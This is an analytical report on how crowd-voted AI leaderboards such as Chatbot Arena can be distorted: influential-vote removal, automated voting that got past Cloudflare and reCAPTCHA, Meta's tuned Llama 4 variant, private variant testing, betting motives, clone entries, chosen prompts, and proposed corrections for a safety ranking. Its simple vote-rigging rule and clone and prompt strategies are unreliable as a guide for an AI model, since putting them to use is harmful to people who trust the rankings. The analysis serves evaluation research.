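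They also repeated the search on rankings that use confidence intervals and allow several models to share first place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, was enough to change which models shared first place. Confidence intervals therefore help, but they account only for chance variation, not for the removal of the most influential votes.

The researchers suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the gaps between models are larger. Experts choosing between two nearly equal models might produce a ranking as fragile as the crowd's.

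*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to added and reversed votes. Dropping five votes, reversing three or adding nine was enough to change first place on the same Chatbot Arena data. The other team needed to drop only two, perhaps because the two studies treated ties differently. Producing a new order that was clear even after allowing for confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average, though often still less than 1% of the votes.

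The nine added votes changed first place even in a version of the test where the researchers chose only which models were compared and the higher-rated model always won. The choice of pairings can therefore decide a very close contest, even if every voter is honest. Removing a whole model had a much wider effect. Without the most influential one and the 6% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, some by as many as ten places.

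In a safety ranking, which few votes decide the result would matter as much as how many there are. An AI judge found the two GPT-4 defeats unusual, so they may have been careless clicks. But an unusual vote against a leading model in a safety ranking could also come from the only voter who noticed a lethal dose in its answer. The search can find such votes, and an organiser could have an expert read them before publishing the ranking.

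### What has happened on the live site

On October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the live Chatbot Arena site and submit votes, getting past both Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA. They voted only for ties, to limit the effect on the data. The test showed that a program could submit votes, but Chatbot Arena also filters votes afterwards, so these may not have been counted.

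The test also revealed a weakness that the simulations had mostly left out. Two models from the Yi-Lightning family, which came out two days later, wrote 20% of the answers, or about 10% each, so each would have appeared in roughly a fifth of the battles, not 1%. The site apparently showed new models more often to collect votes quickly, so an attacker promoting a new model would have had to go through far fewer battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that Chatbot Arena told developers when testing of their models began and which aliases it used, which could have made manipulation easier.

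The Chatbot Arena team said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have rigged votes and made money by betting on the result. The site's operators replied that their filters would have removed such votes, and nobody seems to have verified either account. Later research hasn't settled the question, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) leaves the effect on live rankings to future work. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the votes haven't been manipulated, because a careful attacker would look like an ordinary visitor and outsiders can't inspect the full voting records.

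Betting gives people a clear motive to rig Chatbot Arena votes. In January 2025, Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, was using the Arena to settle bets on which model was best (Mousterou, 2025). Its competitor Kalshi now offers similar bets. Figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million in trading on Polymarket's monthly contracts from August 2025 to October 2026. Monthly trading peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026.

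Trading volume counts every purchase and sale, so it is much larger than what one person could win. Some contracts are also small. Polymarket Explorer showed only about $4,000 for the favourite in a contract on the best model on June 20, 2026. Rigging that contract would not be worth $99,000, but it might be worth $440.

The contract rules also help an attacker in some ways. Both markets use the text leaderboard without style control and check it at a time announced in advance. For December 2026, Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. New York time on the last day of the month, and Polymarket checks at noon. A bettor therefore needs the ranking to be wrong only at that moment, and it wouldn't matter if Arena found the false votes a week later. Arena could make this harder by examining recent votes before counting them, but the leaderboard would then update more slowly.

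Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that a series of high-profile manipulators of other bets on Kalshi and Polymarket had been exposed in the preceding months. The article is about a fake election poll, not Arena.

Developers have a motive to rig votes even without betting, because a high rank is valuable publicity. They can also recognise their own models more easily than any bettor can, and they know when a new one is about to appear. No public evidence shows that a developer has cast false votes.

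## What developers did: Llama 4 and private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can climb an arena's ranking without false votes by choosing which version of a model to enter. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The publicly released version ranked 32nd. Later that month, a study reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed models on the site shortly before launching Llama 4. LMArena disputed much of the study but changed some of its rules.

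### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Testers then noticed that the model on Chatbot Arena was not the one they could download.

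LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the arena version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). Chatbot Arena's voters tend to reward length and a cheerful tone. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it (Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*), behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

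Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. But LMArena also said, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, "We helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4."

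Nobody has shown that any of the votes were dishonest, and 1,417 may have been a fair score for the model that received it. The score misled people because they thought it belonged to a different model.

### Twenty-seven unnamed models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* began in late 2024, when researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, noticed that Chatbot Arena was showing their model Aya Expanse less often than commercial rivals. They asked why and learned that some developers were privately testing several slightly different versions of the same model. They then worked with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and other institutions to examine 243 models from 42 developers, using records that included about two million battles.

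Most of the battles came from data the site had published, which leaves out private models. To find those, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. If a model consistently named the same company, they attributed it to that company. They counted 27 private models from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Including models on the site's image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. They found none from academic labs.

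This method can misattribute a model, because chatbots sometimes name the wrong developer when identifying themselves. The period also included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta may look more unusual than it was. But LMArena didn't dispute the count in its published reply.

An earlier episode also suggests that Google was testing several variants at once. A Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, ChatGPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took first place a day later. The researchers doubt that Google could have developed and tested a new model in a week.

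*The Leaderboard Illusion* called private testing of several variants an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The study counts only four, which it says Cohere entered as part of the research. The counts may differ because LMArena included image models.

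LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear. Even with equal access to testing, a university lab would be at a disadvantage because it rarely has 27 versions of a model to try.

### Picking the best of 27

If a developer tests one model, chance is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. But if the developer tests many models and publishes only the highest score, chance will usually have raised that score.

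Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and the site measures each score with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±20. Each variant has a 2% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 46%. If the developer picks the variant with the highest score, that score will be 20 points too high on average.

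The table gives the average error in the best score for different numbers of equally good variants. It assumes evenly matched opponents and counts only decisive votes.

| Variants tested | About 1,200 votes each (standard error 10) | 400 votes each (standard error 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 27 |
| 27 | 20 | 35 |
| 50 | 22 | 39 |

Going from one variant to ten makes a much bigger difference than going from ten to 27. Even so, 20 points is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026.

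The researchers tried a small version of this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, since two identical models measured this precisely would differ by about 12 points on average. But the complaint still holds, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

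The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. The study first reported that testing ten variants could add about 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives about 14 points if each of 50 variants has 3,000 votes, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. The researchers later revised their estimate to about 50 points for 20 variants, although one summary line in the revised text still has the old figure.

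The larger estimates make sense only if the variants also differ in how much voters like them. Gaining 50 points by testing 20 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce with thousands of votes. Real variants can differ that much. When the researchers entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059. This 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real. Luck is also very unlikely to explain the 30 places between the two Mavericks.

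New votes gradually remove the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of real differences between models. If a variant gained 20 points by luck over 1,200 votes, and the site kept those votes and added 2,000 new ones, its score would still be about seven or eight points too high. By 27,000 votes in total, the error would be less than one point. LMArena is right that this bias fades, but a newly launched model gets most of its publicity before that happens.

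If voters prefer the chosen variant, its score is accurate and more votes will confirm it. LMArena sees nothing wrong with that: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." That defence is reasonable when the developer releases the winning variant and people want a chatbot they will like, but it is no reason to think the winning variant is safer than the other 26.

### More battles and more data

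Testing more variants also gives a developer more of the site's data. In Cohere's tests, going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts it could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, while developers whose models run elsewhere had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

The site also showed some models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the battles the researchers collected in a day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that its policy explained this. The scoring formula corrects for uneven pairings, so appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's score, but it does make the score more precise and give the developer more data.

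The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected that an 8.8% figure for open-source models left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download, and put the share for all open models at 40.9%. The revised study lists 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other downloadable ones, a total of 38.6%. Since the two totals are close, the remaining dispute is mainly about whether the split was fair.

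Old prompts are useful because people ask the same things again. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test the effect of training on such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

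| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human votes. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing different companies' models, and it may not hold for models trained on arena data. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to do well on arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable, but not how many arena points this would add or that any developer has done it.

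Finally, the researchers complained that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. LMArena listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

A retired model's score reflects the prompts people sent while it was active, and prompts change over time. The share in Russian, for example, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In one simulation with four models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another, and battles shifted from the first kind to the second halfway through. Retiring D at that point changed the final order of all four models, because D missed the battles it would have won. A safety ranking would have this problem whenever people discovered new ways to attack chatbots, because older models would keep scores from easier attacks.

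### What changed in the rules

By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* openly allowed developers to test multiple variants. In it, LMArena also introduced a public list of retired models and promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. But Arena's current policy mentions releasing only "a fraction" of its data.

The table compares the study's five recommendations with the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

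| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
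| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena has therefore adopted the recommendation about openness but not the two about private testing. It deals with lucky scores by labelling them. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The current policy covers every model tested anonymously before release and keeps its score "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes, but doesn't give a number.

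The current rules also address the Maverick problem. A developer can now launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

These rules would probably have kept the experimental Maverick off the board, or made Meta release it. A developer could still tune a model for voters, as long as the public can use that model too. For example, a company could offer a chatty version in its app, enter that version in the Arena, and sell a different one to businesses under a similar name.

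The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The current version no longer mentions this option. A few lines in a system prompt can make a model much more cautious, so a safety ranking would need to publish each model's system prompt.

### Who pays Arena

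Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Its paid service, launched in September 2025, gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. According to the investment research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more.

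This gives Arena a financial reason to reject a limit on private testing. It also gives Arena a reason to prioritize its biggest customers when the site is short of capacity. A developer that spends heavily on evaluations learns more about what voters like, which can help it rank higher on the public leaderboard even if Arena treats every vote fairly.

However, Arena's business depends on people trusting the ranking. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that even the appearance of influence could hurt both the public site and the paid service. Arena's customers also compete with each other, so favouring one would anger the others. When LMArena first took venture funding in 2025, it promised that the site would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". The ranking formula is public, and outsiders can check at least part of the data.

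There appears to be no evidence that a payment has changed a score, but Arena still has a conflict of interest because it also sets the testing rules. It decides how many variants a developer may test and which results stay private, and its customers benefit when those rules are lenient. Arena could easily reduce the concern by publishing the number of variants tested next to each model's score.

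The critics also had competing interests. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, and its newest model ranked 19th on the leaderboard at the time, The Logic reported. The study discloses that some of its researchers had submitted models to the arena. The study's count of private models and LMArena's own statements are harder to attribute to rivalry than the study's first estimate of a 100-point gain.

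### What a developer would enter for safety

A developer would have even more reason to enter a special version in a safety ranking than in an ordinary arena. Voters in an ordinary arena reward roughly what customers like, so a company has some reason to release the version that did best. Caution is less popular, as the poor results of refusals on Chatbot Arena suggest, so a company could be tempted to enter a cautious model in the safety ranking and sell a more permissive one.

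Picking the best variant would also inflate a safety score more. At HUMAINE's rate of ties on safety, a new model would get just under 400 decisive votes. With that few votes each, the best of 27 equally safe variants would look about 35 points better than it is, compared with 20 points at 1,200 votes each.

More votes would correct that error, but they wouldn't help if the developer had chosen a variant that only seemed safest. Suppose one variant adds a warning to every answer about medicines, and another gets more of the doses right. Voters can see the warnings but mostly can't check the doses. The first variant could win the private test, be released and keep its high score however many new votes came in. The developer would still have followed Arena's rule that the tested and released versions must be identical.

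An organiser could prevent the simpler kinds of gaming by buying access to the released model as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer when it is testing. It could repeat the test after updates and publish the exact version and system prompt it used. It would also need somebody to check the doses in order to catch the variant with the warnings and the wrong doses.

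## Manipulation without false votes: added models and chosen prompts

People can change an arena's ranking without casting dishonest votes. A developer can enter extra models that beat a rival's model more often than they beat the developer's own, or the developer's supporters can ask only the kind of question its model answers well. In simulations on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, each method raised some models by up to 15 places, and the two combined raised one by 45. Changes to the scoring can reduce these gains, but in a safety ranking someone still has to decide how much each kind of danger should count.

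### How an extra model changes the order

Arena scores rank models by their average win rate (the Borda count), so a model's position depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. In the earlier example, where 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, model A leads when only A and B are on the leaderboard. Adding C puts B in the lead, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B, because B wins every battle against C while A wins only 60%.

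B's developer could therefore gain by entering C, and gain more by entering it several times. The table assumes unlimited votes and the same number of battles for every pair.

| Entries of C | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Leader on the arena scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | A by 70 points |
| 1 | 60% | 70% | B by 53 |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | B by 132 |
| 5 | 60% | 90% | B by 275 |

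*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern, with five people choosing a favourite colour. It suggests a different rule for training chatbots on people's preferences, the maximal lottery. If one option beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it, however many copies of the others there are. In the example above, it would pick A.

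That removes the incentive to enter C, but also the protection the Borda count gave the 40% of voters who rank A last.

### Three strategies on 100,000 votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how far such tricks could move real models in the rankings. They tried to raise each of 55 models in turn, using a public set of just over 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes.

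| Strategy | Most the attacker could add | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, choosing the most useful vote each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| False votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Extra models | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Extra models and chosen prompts | Both of the above | 45 places |

The first row uses the vote-rigging method of Min and colleagues, which recalculates the scores before each vote. The simple rule needs no calculation. The attacker votes for the target model if it is in the battle and for the worse answer otherwise. This rule worked especially well near the top of the ranking. In separate attacks, each on behalf of one model, it lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for Min and colleagues' slower method.

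To test how adding models affects rankings, Fleisig and colleagues searched for the existing model whose copies would help the target model most, then added up to ten copies of it along with its past battles. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to fourth. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move up, since a gain of a few points took them past several rivals.

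The average model in this dataset had about 3,600 battles, so ten extra copies of such a model would add about 36,000 votes, more than a third of the original total. On a live site, the arena would show the new models to its visitors, who would vote on them honestly, so the developer wouldn't have to supply those votes.

Adding a model family can change how other models rank, even if nobody intends it. The researchers compared rankings with and without each developer's family of models and found that its presence could move another model by up to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for only part of this movement. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because one of them had been in more battles than any other model.

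To test chosen prompts, the researchers found the language in which each model ranked highest and added more battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some ranks.

These results probably overstate what supporters could achieve with new prompts. The added battles were copies of old ones. A language could qualify with only 20 battles, so a model's success in that language might rest on a few lucky votes, which the simulation then repeated hundreds of times. Phi-3 Medium did best in Scots, which is hard to explain as a special talent. Across all models, the number of battles in the best language was the strongest predictor of the gain. Fewer battles went with larger gains, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

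Luck is unlikely to explain all of these gains. When the researchers grouped prompts by whether they involved maths, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge, models still rose by up to 14 places. These categories are much broader than Scots, so each presumably contained many more battles. Models also have real strengths and weaknesses in different subjects, as the early comparison of GPT-4 and Llama on Python games and film recommendations showed.

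The 45-place rise from the combined attack was exceptional. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places.

### Why bot checks miss it

Bot checks are designed to detect automated voting, which neither method requires. When a developer adds models, the votes come from ordinary visitors who know nothing about the plan. Supporters who choose prompts can type real questions in Hungarian, read both answers and vote for the better one. Fifty people with ten questions each could enter 500 prompts without a program or multiple accounts, and they wouldn't need to work out which models wrote the answers.

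A check for unusual voting records might flag voters who use Hungarian prompts to favour a model that is unusually good at Hungarian, because that model would often beat higher-ranked models in their battles. But honest Hungarian speakers would have the same kind of record, so deleting those votes would penalise people for asking questions in their own language.

Raising a model's rating takes more sincere votes than false ones. A new model with 3,000 votes needs about 90 false wins to gain ten points. If it wins 70% of sincere votes on a chosen subject against equally rated opponents, the same gain takes about 230 of those votes. Supporters would also have to enter many battles in which the model didn't appear.

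### Does a larger arena help?

Fleisig and colleagues repeated their tests on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. Changing the same percentage of votes produced roughly the same gain in rank, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. At that rate, an attacker who needs 500 prompts in a dataset of 100,000 votes would need about 46,000 on Arena's text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes. Submitting that many would take a large campaign rather than the afternoon needed for 500.

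The larger datasets in this test consisted of repeated battles from the original dataset and had the same 55 models. On a board with 427 models, a developer would need about 78 copies, rather than ten, to make up the same share of entries as in the experiment.

The researchers acknowledge that their dataset is much smaller than the main leaderboard, though similar in size to Arena's boards for code and search. For ethical reasons, they did not try to change models' rankings on the live site, so it is unclear whether Arena's staff would accept ten nearly identical models or overlook a sudden increase in Croatian prompts. A safety board would probably be closer in size to the dataset than to the main leaderboard, because few visitors send risky prompts.

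### Entering the same model twice

A developer can benefit from entering copies of its own model even if all voters have the same tastes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this case mathematically in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula describes voters perfectly and that every pair of models gets the same number of votes. Each developer has a set of different models and decides how many copies of each to enter. It benefits when one of its models ranks first on a leaderboard it cares about, such as the overall board or a board for cheap models.

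Entering a copy of a model gives its developer another chance at a lucky score. It also adds a competitor, which slightly changes the other models' scores and may help or hurt the developer. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters its model five times, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

The paper's main theorem covers models that have a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard their developer values. If there are enough models and enough votes per pair, entering one more copy always raises the developer's expected benefit. The theorem requires many votes because they shrink the disturbance from the added competitor. More votes also reduce luck, but the theorem applies only while the winner is still uncertain. With unlimited votes and no exact ties in quality, luck and the benefit of copies would both disappear.

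Here all the copies appear on the public board, unlike when a developer picks the best of 27 private variants. New votes after the launch don't remove the advantage as long as the developer can point to whichever copy ranks highest.

To estimate the effect's size, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. On the boards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text board, which had more votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, partly because their scores were farther apart.

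Safety votes are even scarcer. On HUMAINE, a new model would get only about seven decisive votes on safety against each opponent. If a developer could enter copies of a model on a leaderboard with so few votes, the middle of the ranking would depend heavily on luck.

### Making developers pick a winner in advance

An arena could limit how many similar models a developer may enter, although Arena sets no fixed limit. To enforce a limit, an arena would need a way to recognise similar models. It could easily merge identical copies that it knew about, but a developer could change a copy slightly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) discusses a related problem in training chatbots, where a near-copy of an answer may just replace an adjective with a synonym. It concludes that removing exact duplicates beforehand can't solve this problem.

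Hays and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need to identify copies. Under "You-Rank-We-Rank", each developer ranks its own models, and the arena fits the scores as usual. It then lowers any model that scored higher than one its developer had ranked above it:

Corrected score = the lowest score among the model itself and all models its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer enters two identical models, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1,488 and Y scores 1,503, the arena lowers Y's score to 1,488. If the scores are reversed, the arena changes neither. In both cases the developer's best score is X's, so entering Y doesn't give the developer a second chance at a higher score.

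The researchers proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain very little by departing from the strategy of entering each different model once. In simulations, the average benefit of entering a copy fell to about zero, although some models still gained up to two places. The method also made the overall ranking more accurate when developers ranked their own models correctly. It usually helped even when they made mistakes, because their rankings added information about models that voters had barely separated.

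However, developers may have reasons to lie about how their own models rank. Suppose a company has a strong paid model and a slightly weaker free one, and cares most about ranking first on the leaderboard for free models. If it honestly ranks the paid model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the free model's score too. Applying the correction separately on each leaderboard solves this, though two models may then appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another version of the correction ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models.

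A developer could also get around the method by entering copies one at a time and ranking each new copy above the previous ones until one gets a high score. Hays and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

You-Rank-We-Rank would not have stopped B's developer in the three-model example. The developer could enter C, truthfully rank B above C, and keep first place. The method removes the reward for luck, but B gains from C because voters disagree, and that gain remains even with unlimited votes.

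### Giving some wins less weight

Fleisig and colleagues tried to limit the effect of extra models by changing how much each win counts, an idea they borrowed from elections. The ordinary Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, so a party can gain by nominating weak candidates. The Pacific island state of Nauru gives one point for first place, half a point for second, one-third of a point for third, and so on, so extra candidates near the bottom make little difference. Political scientists found that nominating extra candidates seemed much less effective in Nauru than in Kiribati, which had used a version of the ordinary count.

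For the arena, the researchers first rank the models by their head-to-head results. A win by the model in place r then has this weight:

Weight = (1 − β) + β / r

When β (beta) is zero, all wins count equally. When β is 0.75, a win by the top-ranked model counts as 1, a win by the tenth-ranked as 0.33 and a win by the fiftieth-ranked as 0.27. The table shows how much extra models could still help at each setting.

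| β | Largest gain | Average best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary formula) | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 |

The researchers preferred a setting of 0.75, which nearly halved the largest gain but slightly raised the average gain. A setting of 0.5 looks like a reasonable alternative because it reduced both and changed the original ranking less. Even without an attack, 0.75 reverses the order of about 40 of the 1,485 model pairs.

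In a safety ranking, the weighting has the same drawback as filters that discard surprising votes. If a low-ranked model beats a popular one by giving the safer answer, its win counts only about a quarter as much as a win by the leader.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of voting theory for AI training, describes another approach, a reweighted Bradley-Terry fit that resists near-copies. It works if small changes to an answer change votes only slightly. That is plausible when a word is replaced with a synonym, but changing one digit in a drug dose can make a safe answer lethal.

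### Giving each kind of prompt equal weight

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering chosen prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving every group the same weight. Five hundred extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian result more precise without giving Hungarian more weight in the ranking. This would also help when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found a question in LMArena's data that many people had submitted because the user community uses it to test models, and warned that such repetition can distort rankings.

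Giving every topic equal weight can leave an unmanipulated ranking nearly unchanged. *DashArena* (2026) used an AI judge to compare eight models at building interactive data dashboards. Equal weighting swapped only two models, whose scores were already too close to separate.

But weighting groups equally gives each vote in a small group more influence. In an Arena release of 100,000 votes, topics had between 357 and 20,986 decisive votes, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). If topics had equal weight, a vote in the smallest would count about 59 times as much as one in the largest, so someone casting false votes would choose the smallest. An organiser would need to set a minimum number of votes per group and check small groups more carefully.

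In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) avoid fixed groups by treating evaluation as a game. One player chooses prompts that separate the models, and two others choose models to compete on them. The ratings come from an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player could improve on alone. Extra copies of a prompt give the prompt player no new options, so they don't affect the ratings.

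They tested the new method on 17 models and 500 difficult prompts. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also ranked first under both the ordinary method and the new one. Adding 250 copies of prompts on which it did badly moved it well down the ordinary ranking, but it stayed first under the new method even with 500 copies. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but near-copies had a limited effect.

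This method gives the most weight to prompts on which the best models differ. This helps identify the strongest model but is less useful for assessing safety. If all the leading models gave equally dangerous advice about eating disorders, prompts on that subject would barely affect the ratings.

### Filling a safety arena with one hazard

Suppose a safety arena covers ten kinds of hazard, with 100 decisive battles on each between models A and B. A handles requests for phishing emails especially well and wins 80 of those battles, but it wins only 45 on each of the other nine hazards. In total it wins 485 of 1,000, which puts it about ten Elo points behind B.

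A's developer now asks its supporters to test the arena with phishing requests. They add 500 battles and honestly vote for the safer answer each time, and A wins 400 of them. A now has 885 wins in 1,500 battles and leads by about 63 points, although neither model has changed and B is still safer on nine of the ten hazards. News coverage of a scam could have the same effect, without anyone planning it, if it led thousands of visitors to try the same request.

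Such a ranking would also reward the wrong kind of safety work. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, developers who tried to maximise ordinary ratings produced models that specialised in the skill the prompts tested most. In a safety arena full of phishing requests, a developer would gain more from improving a model's handling of phishing for the tenth time than from improving its handling of drug doses for the first time.

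Equal weights for the ten hazards would restore B's lead, but supporters could still concentrate on the easiest requests within a group, such as fake bank emails instead of scripts for cloned voices. The list of groups would matter too, because phishing would count three times if the organiser split it into emails, text messages and phone calls. Equal weights also imply that a phishing email is as serious as instructions for a nerve agent, and the organiser can't determine whether that is right by collecting more votes.

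An organiser could prevent most of this by choosing the models and assigning the prompts, as a study with paid participants can, but would lose some of the variety that visitors bring. As a compromise, the organiser could collect visitors' prompts, sort them by hazard, and draw a fixed number from each group at random for other people to judge. Supporters could still send in thousands of phishing requests, but this wouldn't increase the number judged.

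## Whether safety comparisons form a consistent order

Ranking models from best to worst works only if the comparisons are consistent, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Comparisons can be inconsistent even when every vote is honest and nobody picks prompts to favour a model. Chatbot Arena's general votes contain small inconsistencies, and correcting for them hardly changes the ranking. Safety votes could be less consistent, because one model may be the safest on medical questions and the least safe on hacking. The ranking would then depend on how many prompts of each kind people send.

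### How consistent the votes have to be

The mildest requirement for a consistent order is weak stochastic transitivity, which concerns probabilities rather than single battles. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, defines it to mean that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. When this holds for every three models, all the models can be put in order, possibly with ties.

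Strong stochastic transitivity, as defined in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

The Bradley-Terry formula demands more than either, because it fixes the win rate exactly. If odds are wins divided by losses, then:

Odds of A over C = odds of A over B × odds of B over C

If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, A must beat C four to one, which is 80% of battles.

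| Condition | A's required win rate against C, if A beats B and B beats C two to one |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 67% |
| Bradley-Terry formula | Exactly 80% |

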